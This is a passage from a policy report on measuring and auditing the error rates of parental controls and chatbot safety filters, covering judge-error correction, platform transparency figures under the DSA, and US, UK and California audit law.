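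An auditor can correct for a judge's errors by having parents decide some of the same cases. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that dates from 1978. Let *j* be the share of actions that the judge calls mistakes, *s* the share of real mistakes that it recognises and *t* the share of correct actions that it accepts as correct. Then:

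true share of mistakes = (*j* + *t* − 1) ÷ (*s* + *t* − 1)

Suppose a judge labels 25% of a set of refusals as mistakes. If it detects half of the real mistakes and accepts 95% of the correct refusals, the true share of mistakes is about 44%. The parents' sample has to be large enough to estimate both rates, *s* and *t*, well. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the auditor needs about 200 human-labelled cases to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points.

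This correction works badly when mistakes are rare. In the random sample, where the control wrongly blocked 0.4% of what parents would allow, the same judge would report mistakes in about 5% of cases, and nearly all of those would be false alarms. The auditor also can't assume that a judge is equally accurate at every setting of the control. It might be lenient towards polite refusals, which are more common when the control is on. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends against using one correction for several systems unless the evaluator can justify it, and the same should apply to the on and off positions of one control.

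### When the setter's wishes change

A parent who turns the setting on for a thirteen-year-old may want something different two years later, or two weeks later after reading 70 exchanges. Wang and colleagues told participants to revise earlier labels if their criteria changed. This makes the test cleaner, but it measures the filter against what people want at the end of the exercise, which may differ from what they wanted when they chose the setting.

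Having parents judge the same exchanges again can help distinguish a change of mind from inconsistency. If they reverse 14 of 100 decisions after six months, 7 in each direction, they are probably just inconsistent. If 12 of the 14 go from "withhold" to "answer", they have probably become more relaxed, and the auditor needs to collect a new set of decisions.

A TikTok user who marks betting videos "Not Interested" and later starts watching them again may have changed their mind. They may also be trying to stop gambling, and have pressed the button because they did not trust their later self. The viewing data look the same in both cases, so the auditor has to ask the user. This difficulty does not arise with parental controls, because a child's curiosity is not evidence that the parent's wishes have changed.

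### Should there be a single fidelity score?

Parents comparing chatbots would like one number, and few are likely to study a six-row table. The share of decisions on which the control and the parent agree would not work well as that number, because it is a form of accuracy, which is a poor measure of any classifier for rare material. In the random sample, the standard setting got 2,984 of 3,000 exchanges right, one fewer than a control that never blocked anything.

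A better score would count each missed exchange as *c* times as bad as a wrong refusal:

cost = wrong refusals + *c* × missed exchanges

The standard setting made 12 wrong refusals and missed 4 unwanted exchanges, while having no control at all would have missed all 15. The setting is therefore worth having for any parent whose *c* is above about 1.1. Strict is another matter. Reweighting its column in the table suggests about 49 wrong refusals in the random sample. If it caught one more unwanted exchange than standard did, it would suit only parents who think a miss is more than 37 times as bad as a wrong refusal. (More than half of those 49 refusals depend on just three exchanges in the "everything else" row, so the auditor should test more of those first.)

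Parents differ in *c*, so a provider could publish the overblocking and underblocking rates separately, along with the subject that has the highest rate of each. Parents who want a single number could enter their own *c*.

Even then, the rates would be averages over all 60 parents, because the imaginary audit is too small to measure fidelity for each family. Each parent judged only 20 of the sensitive exchanges. If the control got 3 of those 20 wrong, its true error rate on such exchanges for that parent could be anything from about 5% to 36%.

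## Who can audit these controls, and what must providers disclose?

An auditor following these seven steps needs a random sample of real use, accounts where they can turn the control on and off, and permission to send thousands of messages. Providers decide who gets these. People who wanted to check web filters had a similar problem 25 years ago, and a legal exemption meant to help them did little good.

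### Lists that nobody outside could read

The vendors in the library case treated their lists and methods as trade secrets. Even paying customers could not see the lists, and Becker found that a library choosing which categories to block did not really know what it was blocking. N2H2's lawyer got permission to join the trial to object whenever testimony might reveal the company's secrets, and objected several times. The public could enter addresses, one at a time, into a checker on the vendor's website.

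*Expert Report of Benjamin Edelman* describes how Edelman automated this for the library case. His software looked for pages that the Yahoo directory and a filter had classified very differently, such as "Government" in one and "Sex" in the other. It then tested pages that Google listed as related to those. To find which N2H2 category had blocked a page, he retested it with one category switched on at a time. He also saved copies of the blocked pages within 48 hours of the final test so that opposing experts could check his examples. Finnell's and Biek's studies did not allow such checks.

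This method finds mistakes only among the addresses the tester thinks of trying. A researcher with the list itself could have checked a random sample of its entries to estimate what share were wrong.

### An exemption that lapsed

N2H2 encrypted its list of blocked websites. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, bypassing such protection on a copyrighted work is generally illegal, even for research, but the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. According to the US Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*, lists of websites blocked by filters were one of only two classes of work exempted in October 2000. The Office announced a narrower version three years later.

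The exemption removed only one of the legal risks. In *Edelman v. N2H2, Inc*, Edelman said he also feared claims under N2H2's licence, ordinary copyright law and trade-secret law. He planned to publish the list and share his decryption program, but the exemption did not cover distributing such tools. In 2002, represented by the ACLU, he asked a federal court in Massachusetts to declare that he could go ahead.

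Judge Stearns (2003) dismissed *Edelman v. N2H2, Inc* without deciding whether Edelman's research was legal. He reasoned that Edelman had not yet accepted the licence or done the research, so his fear of a lawsuit was only conjecture. He also saw no plausible constitutional interest that outweighed N2H2's right to protect its property from "an invasive and destructive trespass". Edelman could therefore get an answer only by doing the research and waiting for N2H2 to sue him.

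In 2006 the Librarian let the exemption lapse. According to the Federal Register notice (2006), the exemption's supporters had offered no new facts, and nothing in the record showed anyone using it in the previous three years. The supporters had made a poor case, but the lack of use is weak evidence that researchers didn't need the lists, because anyone who decrypted one could still have been sued over the licence or trade secrets.

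### What changes when there is no list

A learned classifier has no list to decrypt, so even someone with a complete copy of the model would have to run messages through it to find out which ones it blocks. This makes some outside research easier, since anyone with an account can test a new sentence. Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to moderation services without needing access to their internals.

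The version of a chatbot that a company sells to developers may differ from the one a child uses, and either can change overnight. Test results may therefore describe a system that no longer exists by the time they are published, as happened to Ersoz and colleagues when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. A saved copy of a filter list, by contrast, would show exactly what the filter blocked on a given day.

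Terms of service are now a bigger obstacle to auditors than encryption. OpenAI's consumer terms have prohibited automated extraction of the chatbot's output and required accurate registration details. A researcher who runs a script from an account registered to a fictitious thirteen-year-old could break both rules. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge held that breaking a website's terms is not by itself a federal computer crime. A company can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. In 2024 the Copyright Office recommended against a DMCA exemption for research on generative AI because it was not persuaded that the DMCA was what hindered researchers.

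### What European platforms report

The European Union requires companies to publish some of these figures. Under Article 15 of its Digital Services Act (DSA), platforms must report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, as the European Commission explains. Since July 2025 they have had to use a common template. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in this format, which cover the second half of 2025. The first three columns of figures are the platforms' own:

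| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Share caught | Implied share of the sample that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible (over 100%) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
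| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube (not advertisements) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

The last column follows from the other three if they all describe the same sample. Every error is either a missed item or a wrong flag, so:

share that broke the rules = (1 − accuracy) ÷ [(1 − share caught) + share caught × (1 − precision) ÷ precision]

Snapchat's three figures can't all come from one sample, though they could be averages across countries. The figures for TikTok, X and Pinterest imply samples made up mostly of content that broke the rules, perhaps because the companies sampled from posts they had already flagged. Precision is much easier to achieve on such a sample. Pinterest's figures imply that it wrongly flagged roughly 11% of the harmless items. If only 1% of items broke the rules, a classifier with the same error rates would have a precision of about 8% instead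 of 96%. (Harmless items in such a sample are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones, so this isn't an estimate of Pinterest's everyday performance.)

YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for systems that, by its own figures, caught only about one in 670 rule-breaking items. It also reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative, so it may have used an unusual definition of a missed item.

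None of these figures measures how well a user's settings work. The DSA defines moderation as action against illegal content or content that breaks the platform's own rules. Someone who hides swearing from their feed is usually hiding posts that the platform allows, so the figures wouldn't include that filter's mistakes. Chatbot replies don't fit the definition either, because it covers content that users provide. The reports do show that companies can produce such figures when they have to, since Facebook and Instagram reported results in all 24 official EU languages.

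The reports also conflict with other data from the same companies. Platforms have to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, and the totals there should roughly match those in the reports. TikTok listed about 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its own rules in its report, but 169 million in the database. For the same kind of action, excluding advertisements, YouTube listed 30 million in its report and 170,000 in the database. These gaps suggest that some comparisons of moderation volume across platforms would be badly wrong, although the European Commission says the new template makes such comparisons easy.

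### Auditors and researchers under the DSA

Article 37 of the DSA could also help. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't have sold the company certain other services in the previous year. The company has to publish the report, though it can remove confidential information. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) compared these reports and found that results were improving but that moderation and transparency reporting were still weak.

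These audits check whether a company has met its duties under the DSA, which do not include ensuring that a setting does what its user intended. However, the Act lists parental controls among the measures a platform might take to protect children. An auditor could therefore ask for evidence that the controls work, but could also accept evidence that they merely exist.

Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request a platform's internal data to study "systemic risks", including those to children and freedom of expression. These requests, open since October 2025, are the most promising legal way to get a random sample of real use. A company that objects that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken its security must propose another way to provide access. Trujillo and colleagues cite earlier work describing substantial obstacles to getting data under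 Article 40. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

### Britain's right to a filter

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 will require the largest platforms to offer adults optional tools that reduce their chance of seeing certain legal content, or that warn them about it. The categories include content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and abuse based on characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. The tools must be designed to work effectively, but the Act sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require platforms to count how often a filter for eating-disorder content hides a recovery group.

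The duty applies only to platforms that Ofcom, the communications regulator, puts on a register. Ofcom planned to publish the register in the summer of 2025, but the organisation behind Wikipedia challenged the rules in court. By the end of 2025, more than two years after Parliament passed the Act, Ofcom was aiming for July 2026 and the duty did not yet apply to any platform.

Ofcom's investigative powers could be more useful than the duty. Ofcom can order a company to run a test and let officials watch the results remotely. It could, for example, ask to see the same thousand posts with a filter on and off, a comparison that outside researchers can rarely arrange.

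### American law protects the filter's maker

Section 230, which blocked Texas's HB 18, also protects companies that make filters. Under Section 230(c)(2)(B), they are not liable for giving others "the technical means to restrict access" to objectionable material. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), an appeals court applied this clause to a security company whose software had blocked another firm's programs. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), the same court held that the clause does not protect a company that blocks a rival's product to harm competition.

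This protection is useful because filters make many mistakes, and few companies would offer one if every wrongly blocked website could sue. But it also lets vendors end lawsuits before they have to hand over records of their mistakes. Section 230 requires online services to tell new customers that parental controls are commercially available, but not how well they work. A law requiring companies to publish error rates would not obviously conflict with this protection, because it would not penalise them for blocking anything.

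### California's chatbot audits

California has gone further for chatbots used by children. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which replaces SB 243's rules for users whom a company knows to be minors. The law is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported it, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

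The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires companies that offer companion chatbots to children to have an outside auditor check their compliance by January 2029. They need another audit every two years, and before any major change that increases the risk to children. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

The auditor can see all documentation reasonably necessary for the audit, but the company can require the auditor to read it on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The law doesn't expressly give the auditor test accounts or samples of conversations. The audit report has to say whether the company has followed its policies and describe how it tested its safeguards, but it doesn't have to include an error rate. A chatbot that wrongly refused a fifth of teenagers' questions about sexual health could pass, because the law mainly covers harmful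 replies and has few provisions on wrongful refusals. It does expressly allow companies to give children age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

The law's closest requirement to measuring fidelity is in a separate design rule. By January 2028, and every two years after that, companies must test with representative groups of parents and children whether people can find and use the safety features. Companies could also use these tests to ask parents which messages the control should block, but the law doesn't require this.

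Parents will see only a high-level summary of the audit on the company's website. The state attorney general will receive a longer summary and can ask for the full report "for cause", but must keep it confidential. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), an earlier ballot proposal that the California Assembly says came from OpenAI and Common Sense Media, would have required audit reports to be submitted to the state. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a June version of SB 1119 would have required annual audits and let the attorney general share details with qualified researchers who agreed to keep them confidential. The final law dropped both ideas.

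It also dropped a public annual report by the attorney general. Cost may have been a factor, since the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) warned that the report would involve "major costs annually".

California also enacted a law on AI auditors on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). CIO Dive reports that the law creates a state registry of these auditors, with standards for independence and integrity.

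Congress has been slower to agree. In June, the House passed a children's online safety package by 267 votes to 117, but the package left out a duty of care that senators consider essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals of its own, some dealing with chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

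### Who should do the checking?

The people with the best access tend to be the least independent:

| Who checks | Access | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Complete | None | Low, since it already has the data and staff |
| An auditor it hires | Whatever the law or contract allows | Partial, since the provider is the customer | Higher, paid by the provider |
| A regulator | Potentially complete, if it has the power to demand data and tests | Strong | High for taxpayers, who must fund specialists |
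| Outside researchers | Usually what any user can see | Strong, unless a provider funds them | Low for the public, but high for small teams |

No one on this list automatically knows what the person who set a control wanted. OpenAI has the conversations, but it doesn't know which refusals a particular parent would have approved of. A university could recruit parents to judge refusals as easily as OpenAI could. The 4,200 decisions in the imaginary audit would take only 70 hours of parents' time, at one minute each. Families could also donate conversations, much as volunteers let Mozilla collect their YouTube recommendations.

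Dividing the work is probably the most practical arrangement. Because providers can measure error rates most cheaply, they would do so using a method the regulator sets, and publish the results. The regulator could order a repeat test on questions the provider had never seen. Outside researchers would get test accounts and a promise that the provider would not ban or sue them for using the accounts responsibly. A hired auditor could check the provider's records, but would add little unless someone had first asked parents what they want the controls to do.

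### Reasons for secrecy

Providers have some good reasons not to publish everything. Edelman wanted to publish N2H2's whole list, which would have given teenagers a large directory of pornography. A chatbot company that published its thresholds and test questions would help people get around its controls.

Publishing error rates is much less risky. Nobody can bypass a filter by knowing that it wrongly refuses 18% of questions about sexual health. Underblocking rates are more sensitive, because a teenager who read that 40% of sexual roleplays get through would know what to try. The provider could publish an overall underblocking rate and give the breakdown by subject only to the regulator. That would make the figures less useful to parents, but the provider could still publish overblocking rates for every subject.

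Privacy is a stronger objection. A random sample of real use would contain teenagers' questions about their bodies, families and mental health, and removing names would not always hide who wrote them. Donated conversations avoid this problem, but families who volunteer may not be typical. Approved researchers could instead work with the data on a secure system and take away only totals. They could also send their analysis code to the provider and get back the totals, but a regulator would have to check that the provider had run it on the right data.

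Trade secrets are the weakest reason for withholding results. Competitors could learn something from a classifier's training data or the model itself, but very little from how often parents disagreed with it. California's rules on reading documents at the company's offices might be reasonable for source code, but they aren't a good reason to keep error rates from the parents who rely on the control.

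For each classifier-based setting, a provider could therefore publish the following without giving away much:

- how often it blocks what setters would allow, by subject, and how often it misses what they want blocked
- how much of that blocking still happens when the setting is off
- how the provider chose the sample, and what share of it setters wanted blocked
- the date of the test and the version of the system
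- how many people asked to reverse a block, how many succeeded and how long it took

A provider that updates its classifier every month could rerun a fixed set of questions after each update and publish any large change in the results. It could repeat the full study with parents once a year. Outside researchers would need advance notice of updates, or temporary access to the old version, to tell whether a new result came from the update or from a difference in their own tests.
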